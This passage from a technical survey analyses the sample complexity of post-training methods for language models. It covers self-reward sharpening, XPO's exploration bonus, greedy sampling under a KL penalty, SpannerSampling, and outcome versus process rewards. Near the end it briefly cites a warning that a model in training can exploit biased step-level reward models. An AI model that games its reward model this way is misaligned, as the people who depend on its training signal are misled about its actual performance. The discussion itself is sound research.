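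log π_base(y) − log π_base(y′) = ⟨y − y′, θ*⟩

The learner knows y and y′ and observes the left side exactly, so each pair gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. Any d independent equations determine the weights.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the responses are 24 points spaced evenly around a circle, y* is at 30 degrees, and the base model happens to produce the points at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Apart from a shared constant, their log-likelihoods are 0.50, −0.87 and −0.50. The points at 90 and 270 degrees differ by (0, 2) in coordinates and by 1.00 in log-likelihood, so the second weight is 0.50. The points at 90 and 180 degrees differ by (1, 1) in coordinates and by 1.37 in log-likelihood, so the two weights add up to 1.37 and the first is 0.87. The point (0.87, 0.50) lies at 30 degrees, so three ordinary draws have located y* even though none of them was close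 to it.

The offline regression from the previous section makes this inference automatically. For linear softmax models, its loss on a pair simplifies to

β² · ⟨y − y′, θ − (1 + 1/β)θ*⟩²

which is zero on d independent pairs only if θ = (1 + 1/β)θ*. Those are the weights of the sharpened model. So the regression succeeds with d pairs, or 2d responses, all from the base model. The theorem for the regression doesn't show this, because C_conc is exponential in d.

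The calculation requires the sampled differences to span all d dimensions, which they almost certainly do if the responses are spread over the whole sphere. In that case the learner could also ignore the likelihoods and fit a linear model to the sampled responses alone, but this would take roughly d² samples instead of d.

The exponential saving in the example therefore comes from fitting a structured model to the draws instead of imitating the best ones. XPO and the plain regression both get this saving, so it is not evidence for exploration. Exploration could matter if nearly all the responses lay in a lower-dimensional slice of the sphere and y* lay outside it, because the base model's samples would then leave some of the weights undetermined.

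### A case that does need exploration

Suppose there are a million responses and a single feature, which is 1 for one response and 0 for all the others. The base model's weight on the feature is θ* = 1, so the response with the feature is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as any other, and it is y*. Its probability is about 2.7 in a million, so C_cov is about 370,000.

Two ordinary responses have the same feature and the same self-reward. Comparing them gives the equation 0 = 0 · θ*, which every value of θ* satisfies, so the regression learns nothing until one of its pairs includes the special response. The chance that 10,000 draws include it is only 2.7%. SFT-Sharpening needs just as many draws to obtain it.

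XPO finds it almost immediately. In the first round the current model is the base model, and both responses are almost certainly ordinary. The squared term is then zero for every θ, so only the bonus distinguishes between models. It favours a low value of

log π_θ(y′) = −log( 999,999 + e^θ )

which means the largest θ that the class allows. The new model gives the special response virtually all the probability. In the second round the learner generates it, looks up its likelihood and finds that it is e times as likely as the base model's response. That makes four responses in total, against an average wait of 370,000.

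This case meets the theorem's conditions. The margin is e − 1 ≈ 1.72, but the theorem requires γ < 1, so we set γ just under 1. With δ = 0.1, β is about 0.03, and the sharpened model has θ ≈ 35. The class must allow weights up to B ≈ 51.

The theorem's bound is useless at this size because, even on favourable assumptions, it comes to billions of samples, while looking up every response would take a million. The four-response result comes from following the algorithm directly. The bound becomes useful when there are far more responses. With 10^100 responses, the number of 20-token sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is on the order of 10^19 samples for ε = 0.1, ignoring a constant that the proof doesn't specify, while C_cov is about 4 × 10^99.

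However, a learner that knows the features could solve for θ* after a single ordinary draw, because the exact probability of an ordinary response is 1/(999,999 + e^θ*). The regression can't do this because it uses only differences, but another offline method could.

Now suppose there are a hundred special responses, each with its own feature, and the base model puts a weight of 1 on one of these features and 0 on the others. An ordinary response has the same probability whichever special response is favoured, so a learner can tell from its likelihood that a favoured response exists but can no longer tell which one it is. A learner limited to base samples has to wait for y* itself, which still takes about 370,000 draws on average. XPO tries the special responses one after another and needs about 100 rounds.

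The saving depends on how much the learner knows in advance. It can skip the 999,900 ordinary responses only because it knows from the model class that they are all equally likely. If each of the million responses had its own feature, d would be a million and the class would rule out nothing. Finding y* by looking up one response after another would then take about half a million lookups on average, more than the 370,000 draws needed without exploration.

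### Conditions on the result

XPO also has more access to the base model than SFT-Sharpening does, because it can query the likelihood of any response. In the example with a hundred special responses, this access matters most, since a learner that has it could go through the hundred in order without any bonus. The extra access is easy to get for a developer who holds the model's weights, but it means that the theorem compares methods with different levels of access. Huang and colleagues expect their lower bound to hold even with this access, so XPO's advantage comes from the structure of particular model classes.

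Known features are a stronger condition. If a developer knew the features and could also read off θ*, rescaling θ* would be enough, with no learning needed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the linear result quite stylized. They defend it as a result about a learner without access to the weights, and as one instance of a theorem that covers any class with a small SEC. But their paper and Xie and colleagues' give explicit calculations only for linear models and small finite tables, and neither estimates the SEC of a transformer.

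The theorem also assumes that the learner can minimise the loss exactly in every round, which may be computationally intractable. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for linear softmax models. Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β falls towards zero, and sharpening needs a very small β.

### A small test with preference data

Xie and colleagues tried the original XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with another model supplying the preferences. They ran three rounds, each with a large batch of pairs, and compared the result with the same procedure without the bonus:

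| Benchmark | Starting model | Without bonus | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.6 | 63.7 |

The bonus added about two points on each chat benchmark. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift chat results by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise. Training without the bonus produced most of the improvement over the starting model on both benchmarks.

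They also compared XPO with a model whose developers had generated four times as many responses and trained on the best and worst of every eight. That model scored higher than the XPO model on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7) and GSM8K (78.6) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). This suggests that XPO may save samples, but the evidence is one training run on a task with external feedback. It does not test sharpening or show that the XPO model found responses the starting model almost never gave.

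More recently, *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) encourages exploration by rewarding a whole set of responses for accuracy and for varied reasoning strategies. It reports higher pass@k on reasoning benchmarks.

### The four upper bounds

The table compares the guarantees that Huang and colleagues prove for sharpening. The sample counts omit constants, minor logarithmic factors and the dependence on the failure probability ρ.

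| | SFT-Sharpening, fixed N | SFT-Sharpening, early stopping | Regression on pairs | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | C_cov · log\|Π\| / (δε²) | C_cov · log\|Π\| / (δε) | C_conc · log³(C_loss · \|Π\|) / (γ²δ²ε²) | SEC · log\|Π\| · R_max² · log²(\|Y\|/δ) / (γ²δ²ε²) |
| What must be small | Average wait for y* | Average wait for y*, counting only one response if several tie | Concentrability of every model in Π | SEC of the class |
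| Source of responses | Base model | Base model | Base model | Half base model, half current model |
| Likelihoods available | Of drawn responses | Of drawn responses | Of drawn responses | Of any response |
| Π must contain | Distribution of best-of-N winners | Distribution of early-stopping winners | π_β, with β about γδε | π_β, with β about γ/log(\|Y\|/δ) |
| Margin | None | None | γ on every prompt | γ on every prompt |

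## Whether sampling from the updated model is enough

Most reinforcement learning on language models has no exploration bonus like XPO's. It draws responses from the current model, scores them, updates the model and repeats, so it explores only through the randomness of sampling. Theorists call this greedy sampling, which is different from greedy decoding. The learner treats its current reward estimate as exact, finds the best model for that estimate, and samples from that model at random.

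### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

The case for greedy sampling rests on the KL penalty. In the standard setting, the learner gets a prompt in each of T rounds, draws one or two responses and receives noisy feedback on them. It then picks the reward function R̂ that best fits all the feedback so far, from a finite class F of functions with values between 0 and 1. The next model is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp( R̂(x, y)/β )

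Regret is the sum, over T rounds, of how far each round's model falls short of the best possible value of the penalised objective. Without the penalty, worst-case regret grows as √T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the penalty, an optimistic learner's regret grows only as log T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same growth in T without optimism, for a learner that samples one response from the current model and one from the base model and sees which is preferred.

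Part of the explanation is that the penalised objective is curved near its optimum, so small errors in the reward estimate cost very little. If R* is the true reward, the shortfall in one round is at most

(1/β) · E_π′[ ( R̂(x, y) − R*(x, y) )² ]

where π′ is the optimal model for some mixture of R̂ and R*. The squared error of an estimate typically falls as 1/t after t rounds, and adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

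But the learner's data come from its own past models, not from π′, and its errors must be small on the responses that π′ gives. The penalty helps here too. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(R/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), so no candidate optimum can change a response's base probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction. At β = 1, a response with a base probability of 1% has a probability between 0.37% and 2.7% under every candidate. The learner therefore keeps sampling every response that any candidate makes likely. Without a penalty, the optimum would always give the same response, and a learner that came to always give the wrong one might never sample the right one again.

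Two candidates can differ from each other by a factor of up to e^(2/β), and this factor enters the bound. Zhao and colleagues avoid it through optimism. If the estimated reward is never below the true one, they can replace π′ in the proof with the current model, which is the model that produces the samples. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, keep the exponential factor but remove a different one, the eluder dimension d_F. Like the SEC, it measures how often a class can be surprised by new responses. Up to constants, the regret bounds are:

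| Sampling | Feedback | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Preferences | (1/β) · e^(2/β) · d_F · log(\|F\|T) |
| Greedy | Rewards | (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(\|F\|T) |
| Optimistic | Rewards | (1/β) · d_F · log(\|F\|T) |

For rewards that are linear in D features, d_F is about D · log T, so the greedy bound in the second row is smaller than the optimistic one when e^(2/β) is below D. With 1,000 features, this requires β above about 0.29. Wang and colleagues make the same general point, that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under a strong penalty but loses that advantage to optimism as the penalty weakens.

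The exponential factor grows quickly as β shrinks. Wu and colleagues give it as e^(1/β) in their main text, but their proof has 4(1/β) · e^(2/β + 1), which is about 80 at β = 1, about 13,000 at β = 1/3 and 53 billion at β = 0.1. For general preferences, which need not come from an underlying reward, the exponent in the proof rises to 9/β. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) write in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice.

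Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses and each prompt represented by five random numbers. At β = 1, averaged over five runs, greedy sampling accumulated regret at nearly the same rate as optimistic methods and ended with slightly more. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. These conditions are easy for greedy sampling because even at β = 1/3, no candidate optimum makes a response more than 20 times as likely as it is under the base model. The simulations therefore don't cover cases where the base model rarely gives the right answer but the optimum usually does.

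### The same guarantee from the base model's samples

These theorems justify leaving out the bonus, but they give no reason to prefer the updated model's samples to the base model's. The bounded ratio makes the base model's samples informative too. Wu and colleagues prove this themselves in a theorem about fixed data. If all the pairs come from the base model, the coverage factor in that theorem is 1, and the learner comes within ε of the optimum with

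m ≈ 6(1/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(|F|/ρ) / ε

pairs. The online theorem, converted from regret to a number of rounds, has the same exponential factor and an additional d_F.

With direct rewards, a small change to the argument makes the comparison even less favourable to the greedy learner. A learner that always samples from the base model only has to convert errors under the base model into errors under π′, which introduces a factor of e^(1/β). A greedy learner must convert errors under one candidate into errors under another, which can introduce a factor of e^(2/β). This comparison does not appear in any of these papers, and it concerns upper bounds rather than actual performance. Still, it means logarithmic regret is not evidence for on-policy sampling.

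### When β is small enough to sharpen a model

Logarithmic regret is also less of an achievement when the penalty is strong, because the target is then close to the base model. If the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a learner could match the target exactly at β = 1 and still be wrong almost every time. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that low regret on the penalised objective need not mean low regret on the reward alone.

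They also work out when logarithmic regret is possible, proving nearly matching upper and lower bounds for K unrelated responses to a single prompt. Ignoring further logarithms, the best achievable regret is about (K/β) · log T if β is at least √(K/T), and about √(KT) if β is smaller. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at β = 0.1. Below that, worst-case regret is about as high as with no penalty, even for an optimistic learner.

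Sharpening needs a small β relative to the range of the rewards. If the self-rewards span a range of R instead of 1, the bounded ratio becomes e^(R/β). Suppose the base model gives y* with probability p and the target gives it with probability at least 1 − δ. The target has then multiplied the probability of y* by at least (1 − δ)/p, so

e^(R/β) ≥ (1 − δ)/p

The greedy bounds contain the square of the left side. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.4, that square is at least 360,000, while a learner that draws from the base model finds y* after 1,000 draws on average. None of the papers includes this calculation, which applies to every β that makes the target sharp. The ratio bound is a limit on coverage, so a proof that relies on it can't remove the dependence on coverage.

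The guarantee is worse at the β used in the XPO theorem, γ/(2 · log(2|Y|/δ)). The most likely response leads every other by a factor of at least 1 + γ, so R is at least log(1 + γ). For γ up to 1, this gives

e^(R/β) ≥ (2|Y|/δ)^1.38

which is more than the total number of responses. Looking up the likelihood of every response would take fewer samples than the greedy guarantee requires.

A simple example proves that greedy sampling can fail, which a loose bound alone does not. Suppose there are two responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the base model gives B once in 22,000 draws. At β = 0.05, the optimal model gives B more than 99.99% of the time. Until B appears, the learner has only seen A, and its data are consistent with any reward for B. If it scores B the same as A, its updated model is identical to the base model, so it needs 22,000 draws on average to see B, whereas an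 optimistic learner would try B almost at once.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this for Online DPO, which draws both responses from the current model and learns from preferences. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model with two possible responses for which the method can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor in their bound is necessary. The Online DPO result suggests that some exponential dependence on 1/β is necessary, though the exponent in that result is one-sixteenth of theirs.

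The same thing can happen in sharpening, where the rewards are exact. In the earlier example with a hundred special responses, only XPO's bonus distinguishes between candidates that fit the ordinary responses equally well. A learner that breaks such ties by keeping its current model continues to sample from the base model and needs about 370,000 draws to reach y*, while XPO needs about 100 rounds.

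### Judging only the top response

To keep penalised regret low, the learner must reproduce a whole distribution, which is more than many users need. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) instead measures the reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward function ranks highest. By this measure, the total regret of greedy sampling stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. In a simulation, cumulative regret levelled off while the learner was still collecting data from a randomised model.

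This criterion is closer to sharpening, where only the top response matters. The result assumes that, for every reward function in the class, the best response beats all others by a minimum margin. With this margin, a finite amount of data is enough to identify the best response, even though the learned probabilities are still slightly wrong.

The result still depends on coverage, through constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Kang also proves that with n comparisons of base-model responses, the expected loss falls exponentially, as e^(−sn) for some rate s. Suppose two reward functions in the class differ only on one response, which is the best response under one function but not the other. If the base model produces that response with probability p, the n comparisons all miss it with probability (1 − p)^(2n), or about e^(−2pn), so s can't be much larger than 2p. If p is one in a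 million, halving the expected loss takes at least about 350,000 comparisons. This theorem's exponential rate also doesn't require on-policy sampling.

### Repeating self-rewarded training

Training in repeated rounds might also make up for a poor start, because if each round makes the model a little sharper, the next has better samples to learn from. Fu and colleagues study this for the regression on pairs. In round t, the learner draws n pairs from the current model π_t, uses log π_t as the reward, and penalises distance from π_t instead of from the base model.

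If every update were exact, each round would raise the current model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β, so eight rounds at β = 1 would raise the base probabilities to the power 256. Repeated rounds could therefore sharpen the model strongly without a very small β in any of them. Kim and colleagues show that penalising distance from the previous model also makes training on a fixed reward collapse onto a single response. They count this collapse as a flaw because they want a particular distribution, but it is the goal of sharpening.

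The theorem of Fu and colleagues allows for errors due to limited samples. Write y_t* for the response that π_t gives most often. The theorem uses two constants: c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its own top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest lead, in log-likelihood, of that response over the next. If the model class contains the optimum for each update and β is at most about 1/√n, then after T rounds

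P_x[ π_T(y_T* | x) ≤ 1 − δ ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √C_cov / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

leaving out logarithms. C_cov appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

The problem is that the definition of c includes the starting model. If the base model gives its top response with probability at least c on every prompt, then 1/p is never above 1/c, and neither is its average, C_cov. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays. The expression in brackets always lies between 1/√c and 2/√c, so no number of rounds can improve the bound by more than a factor of two. The corollary on how many rounds are enough has the same problem. It gives the number as about log(c · C_cov)/log(1 + √(nc)), which is never positive because c · C_cov is at most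 1.

Even the factor of two comes only from how the theorem is stated. The first step of the proof bounds the failure rate after a single round by about √C_cov/(γδ√n), which is no larger than the limit of the theorem's bound after infinitely many rounds. It can be much smaller, because C_cov is an average and c is a worst case. For example, if the base model gives y* with probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.01 on the rest, √C_cov is 1.7, while 1/√c is at least 10.

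The assumption about c is also demanding in later rounds because it requires each trained model to be reasonably confident on every prompt. The theorem is meant, in part, to show that training produces confident models.

The theorem also has the same flaw as the lower bound from Fu and colleagues, because it defines success by the final model's own top response instead of the base model's y*. The earlier gibberish candidate, which gives its meaningless string 95% of the time, would therefore count as a success at δ = 0.1.

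Smaller errors can also permanently change the target, because each round takes its reward from the model before it. Suppose the base probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and a slightly inaccurate first round swaps the first two. Eight exact rounds at β = 1 then raise the second response's probability to 99.9%. Keeping log π_base as the reward throughout would avoid this. The later experiments with repeated fine-tuning on checked answers also use a fixed reward, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

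### Where on-policy sampling saves samples

There is a better argument for on-policy sampling, and it starts after the learner has found something worth refining. Kim and colleagues analyse a form of Online DPO that draws a large batch from the current model in each round and has no bonus. Their models are linear softmax models with weights within a distance R of the starting point, and β is about 1/R. Let C measure how badly a model at that distance can cover the features that vary under the target. To get within ε of the target's weights, ignoring constants and the other logarithmic factors, the two approaches need

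- base-model samples only: C/ε²
- on-policy batches: C · log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger

With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, learning from the base model's preference pairs takes a million samples, while on-policy sampling takes about 46,000. The million is a lower bound for any method that learns from those pairs, so the gap is not just due to loose analysis. The first on-policy batch gives a rough estimate of the target. The model trained on that batch covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative, and the process repeats.

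Both approaches need about C samples before they learn anything useful. On-policy sampling reduces the number of samples needed to refine an estimate, but not the number needed to first find the responses that matter. To remove the dependence on C, Kim and colleagues have to choose samples deliberately. They draw half of each batch from a distribution computed in advance from the features to cover every direction in which responses can differ. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of samples grows as D · R²/ε² for D features, regardless of coverage. As with XPO's linear result, the learner has to know the features.

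With preference feedback, updating the sampler also makes good responses easier to tell apart. Suppose a good response and a very good one have rewards 10 and 11 points above a typical base-model response. They win 99.995% and 99.998% of comparisons with it, so telling them apart takes an enormous number of comparisons. Against a response as good as the first, they would win 50% and 73%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* by periodically replacing the model that supplies the comparison response with a newer one. Together with an exploration bonus based on preferences, this makes the number of samples polynomial in the reward range, instead of exponential as in XPO's original guarantee. That exponential is different from the e^(2/β) in the greedy bounds.

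Neither saving carries over directly to sharpening, because self-rewards are exact. In linear models, such as the earlier example on the sphere, exact rewards soon determine the weights, leaving nothing for later rounds to refine. Real language models are not linear and their training is never exact, so on-policy batches may still help by correcting errors on the responses the model currently gives.

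The theory therefore supports on-policy sampling without an exploration bonus when the feedback is noisy and the first batch is large enough to include the responses that the target favours. It also supports greedy sampling under a strong penalty, though samples from the base model would work as well there. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a budget of a million samples, the greedy bounds can be informative only if the penalty coefficient β is above about 0.15, where no response becomes more than about 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model gives the right response once in a billion draws, neither guarantee applies, and the learner needs either a better base model or deliberate exploration in a class with usable structure.

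## When a checker supplies the reward: the limit set by the base model

Sharpening trains a model to give the response it already rates highest, whether or not that response is correct. A checker that marks final answers, such as a program that compares numbers or runs unit tests on code, adds information from outside the model and changes the target to a correct response. But the checker can only mark the responses it receives, so the model still has to produce a correct response before it can learn from one.

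The sharpening theorems count drawing and scoring a response as a single operation. With a checker, the two steps can require very different resources. Checking a formal proof may take minutes, and a human grader costs more than a proof checker, while drawing another response takes only computing time.

### Data cost and computing cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. T_data is the number of responses that the learner submits for a reward, and T_comp is the number that it draws from a model. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the learner has to come within ε of the best value of the KL-penalised objective. The models are linear softmax models, as in XPO's linear example, but built on the base model:

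π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β )

If the reward is linear in the d features, the best model belongs to this class. The learner sees a response's features only after sampling it, unlike in XPO's example.

Their coverage measure, written C_max here to keep it apart from the average C_cov, is

C_max = max over x and y of π_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

where π_β is the optimum of the penalised objective. A single badly covered prompt can make C_max large, but it can't exceed e^(R_max/β).

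No earlier method kept both the number of rewards and the amount of computation low. Online DPO requests a reward for every response it draws, and in the worst case needs about C_max or e^(R_max/β) rewards, whichever is smaller. XPO needs only about d²/ε² rewards regardless of coverage, but nobody knew how to minimise its loss in polynomial time.

### Drawing many responses and checking few

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, uses the base model's samples to decide which responses to check. In the earlier example, response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and the base model gives B once in 22,000 draws. Every copy of A has the same features, so the learner doesn't submit pairs of A's. When B appears, its features are new, so the learner submits A and B as a pair. By then it has used two reward queries and about 22,000 draws.

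In general, the algorithm draws pairs of responses from the base model and submits a pair for scoring only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs cover poorly. The number of features, d, limits how many pairs can qualify, however many the algorithm draws. It then fits a linear reward to the scored pairs and starts to explore. In each round, it draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(fitted reward/β), but ignores the fitted reward in directions that are still poorly covered, which keeps the number of rejected draws near C_max. It submits the accepted response for scoring together with an ordinary draw from the base model, then refits the reward.

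Ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are

T_data ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² / min(ε, β)

T_comp ≈ C_max · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

Coverage affects only the number of draws, but that number can be very large. With R_max = 1, d = 10, β = ε = 0.05 and C_max = 22,000, the formulas give 40,000 rewards and about 10^16 draws. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors in T_comp can be improved.

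The algorithm also never updates the language model's weights, so it has to repeat the rejection step for every new prompt, which takes about C_max draws per answer. Fine-tuning is supposed to make these repeated draws unnecessary, so a developer would still have to train a model on the accepted responses.

Some related methods are more practical. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes the features from the model's hidden states and favours responses whose features are new. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports using fewer than 20,000 human choices to match a model trained on 200,000. That system also updates its models as the choices arrive, so exploration may account for only part of the tenfold reduction.

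### Why the draws are hard to avoid

Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can't be economical with rewards and also avoid the dependence on coverage. Their construction has one prompt and Y possible responses. The base model nearly always gives the same ordinary response, and gives one hidden response with a small probability p. Only the hidden response earns a reward. Its features form a vector θ* of length 1, and every other response has features of zero. The learner may draw from π_θ for any θ it likes. Even so, it must either submit at least Y/8 responses or make on the order of

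min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

draws, where C is an upper limit on C_max.

Drawing from π_θ multiplies the odds of the hidden response by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). This factor exceeds e only if ⟨θ, θ*⟩ exceeds β, which happens for a random θ in d dimensions with probability at most e^(−β²d/2). With β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, finding a good direction takes about 22,000 attempts, which is about as long as waiting for the base model to produce the hidden response.

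The bound depends on hiding probabilities from the learner. Foster and colleagues' oracle returns a response and its features but not its probability, and they say that probabilities might reveal more. In this construction, they reveal everything. Under π_θ, the ordinary response has probability

(1 − p) / ( 1 − p + p · e^(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β) )

Looking this up at θ = 0 gives p, and each additional θ gives one inner product with θ*. With 8,000 features, 8,001 look-ups determine θ*, and a single draw from π_θ* then almost certainly produces the hidden response. This calculation, which is not in the paper, needs exact probabilities from reweighted models, and these are hard to obtain when the reweighting applies to whole responses. If the learner can only draw from the base model, it can learn p from the probabilities it sees but not which response is hidden, so the dependence on coverage remains.

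Methods such as XPO explore by changing the training loss, then sample from whichever model in the class minimises it. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner restricted to submitting samples from models π_θ can both run in polynomial time and use only polynomially many rewards. This holds even if "polynomial" includes powers of e^(1/β), which is as much time as SpannerSampling needs when R_max = 1. The proof assumes that certain logic problems take exponential time. It builds such a problem into the features, so that every π_θ gives nearly all its probability to a useless response unless θ encodes a good solution. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because its sampler ignores uncertain directions, which no single π_θ can reproduce.

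XPO's small sample count therefore doesn't translate into a fast algorithm for this class in general. However, the proof uses deliberately difficult features, so the theorem leaves open how well gradient descent on XPO's loss works for an ordinary network.

### Searching only after a mistake

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, by Alireza Mousavi-Hosseini and Murat Erdogdu, analyses a setting closer to everyday training, in which gradient steps update a single model. The model writes N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and each token's probability is proportional to exp(⟨w, φ⟩), where φ describes the prompt and the text up to and including that token. Each prompt x has one correct response, c(x).

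They assume a token-level margin γ, meaning that some weight vector w* of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token whenever the preceding tokens are correct. The features have length at most 1. This margin is not interchangeable with the γ in the sharpening theorems, which compared the probabilities of whole responses.

The update after a response y is

w ← w + η · r(x, y) · ∇ log p_w(y | x)

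where η is the step size and p_w is the model with weights w. The reward r is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. A wrong response leaves the model unchanged, and a right one causes an ordinary supervised step on that response. So this policy gradient method is supervised fine-tuning on checked responses, with new responses drawn as training proceeds. GRPO also pushes down the probability of wrong responses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu argue that no such refinement can improve the worst-case rate under the margin assumption alone.

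For each prompt, the learner first submits one response from the current model. If it is wrong, the learner tries up to m more, drawing each from the base model or from uniformly random tokens with equal probability, and stops when the checker accepts one. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, then m should be about 1/α, and the number of reward queries needed for an expected error of ε is about

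( 1/α + 1/ε ) / γ²

The two query counts add because a linear learner with margin γ makes only about 1/γ² mistakes, and only a mistake triggers a search of 1/α queries. The other prompts, about 1/(γ²ε) of them, take one query each. With 1/γ² = 100, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the total is 110,000 queries. A learner that searched with the base model on every prompt would need 10 million.

This saving comes mostly from using the current model to identify which prompts need no further search. A supervised method can save samples in the same way. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, start from a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that draws about d · C_seq/ε responses. Here d measures the complexity of the model class, and C_seq is 1 divided by the lowest probability, across all prompts, that the base model gives the correct response. They then train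 a series of models, each on prompts that the earlier ones tend to get wrong, and combine the models by voting. This reduces the number of responses to about d · C_seq + d/ε, although every training response still comes from the base model.

### A quantile instead of an average

Base models don't have the same α on every prompt, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile:

LQ(ε) = the largest α for which π_base(c(x) | x) ≤ α on at most a share ε of prompts

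Strictly, LQ(ε) is the supremum of such α. A learner that may fail on a share ε of prompts can ignore the hardest ones, and 1/LQ(ε) is roughly the number of samples needed to get a correct answer on the hardest remaining prompt. In the formula above, 1/LQ(ε) replaces 1/α.

In the earlier mixture where 1% of prompts were nearly hopeless, the average wait was about 10,000 draws. With the correct response as the target, 1/LQ is 2 when the learner is allowed to fail on 2% of prompts and a million when it is allowed to fail on only 0.5%, a jump that an average can't show. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues contains the same information, but it takes a chosen number of draws and gives the share of prompts that need more.

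Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the dependence on 1/LQ(ε) is unavoidable in the worst case if the checker marks only whole responses. When the base model does no better than choosing tokens at random, 1/LQ(ε) is k^N. They call such prompts off-support, although a softmax model gives every response a nonzero probability.

Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier in this setting. With n labelled examples, ordinary supervised training reaches an error of about 1/(γ²n), ignoring logarithms. For any pre-training method, some set of prompts has a likelihood quantile no better than k^(−N) for errors below roughly that level. With 1/γ² = 100 and n = 100,000, pre-training gets the error down to about 0.1%, and outcome rewards may need exponentially many queries to get it much lower.

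This is a worst case in which the model learns nothing about the unsolved prompts from the solved ones. A mediocre base model can still improve a lot. If α is 0.1 on every prompt, the base model is wrong 90% of the time, but reaching 1% error takes only about 110/γ² queries.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores only the finished response, while a process reward scores each step. In the theorem, the process reward marks every prefix (the response up to a given token) as correct or incorrect.

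A combination lock with 20 dials (N = 20) and ten digits per dial (k = 10) shows how much this can matter. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, there are 10^20 combinations to try. If each dial also clicks at the right digit, and the learner sets the dials in order, it needs at most ten tries per dial, or 200 in all.

A base model that favours the right digits shortens both searches. The table gives the average number of reward queries when the learner draws from the base model until it succeeds:

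| Probability of the right digit at each position | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (random guessing) | 10^20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | about 1,050,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |

In the last row, the process reward needs more queries, but each query covers only one new token. Eight complete responses contain 160 tokens, so the process reward still requires generating fewer tokens.

For training with process rewards, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu again let the learner try the current model first. If that fails, the learner builds a response token by token, drawing each candidate from the base model or at random. With k = 10 and N = 20, it allows up to 80 tries per token, which completes the response at least 70% of the time even if the base model never offers a right digit. The total is about

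( N · min(1/LQ_token(ε), k) + 1/ε ) / γ²

reward queries. LQ_token is the likelihood quantile for the least likely token of the correct response, given the correct tokens before it. In the worst case the first term is Nk instead of k^N.

With 1,000 positions and a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Nk is 100 million per search, so the base model still has to make the right tokens reasonably likely.

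The theorem also assumes an unusually good reward, one that identifies every correct prefix of the one correct response without error. In practice, developers usually train a model to score the steps, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and miscalibrated, and that the model in training can exploit them. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, sampling with an approximate step-level reward model can still take time exponential in the length of the response.

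### A simulation and a pair of Qwen models

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu simulated both kinds of reward with 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 32. Their prompts clustered around 32 centres, and after pre-training, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10^(−12) on four of them. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient, drawing responses from the current model for 1,024 prompts per step.

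With outcome rewards, the probability of the correct response on those four centres stayed near zero, and the test error stopped falling. With process rewards, the average probability on them rose, and the error kept falling.

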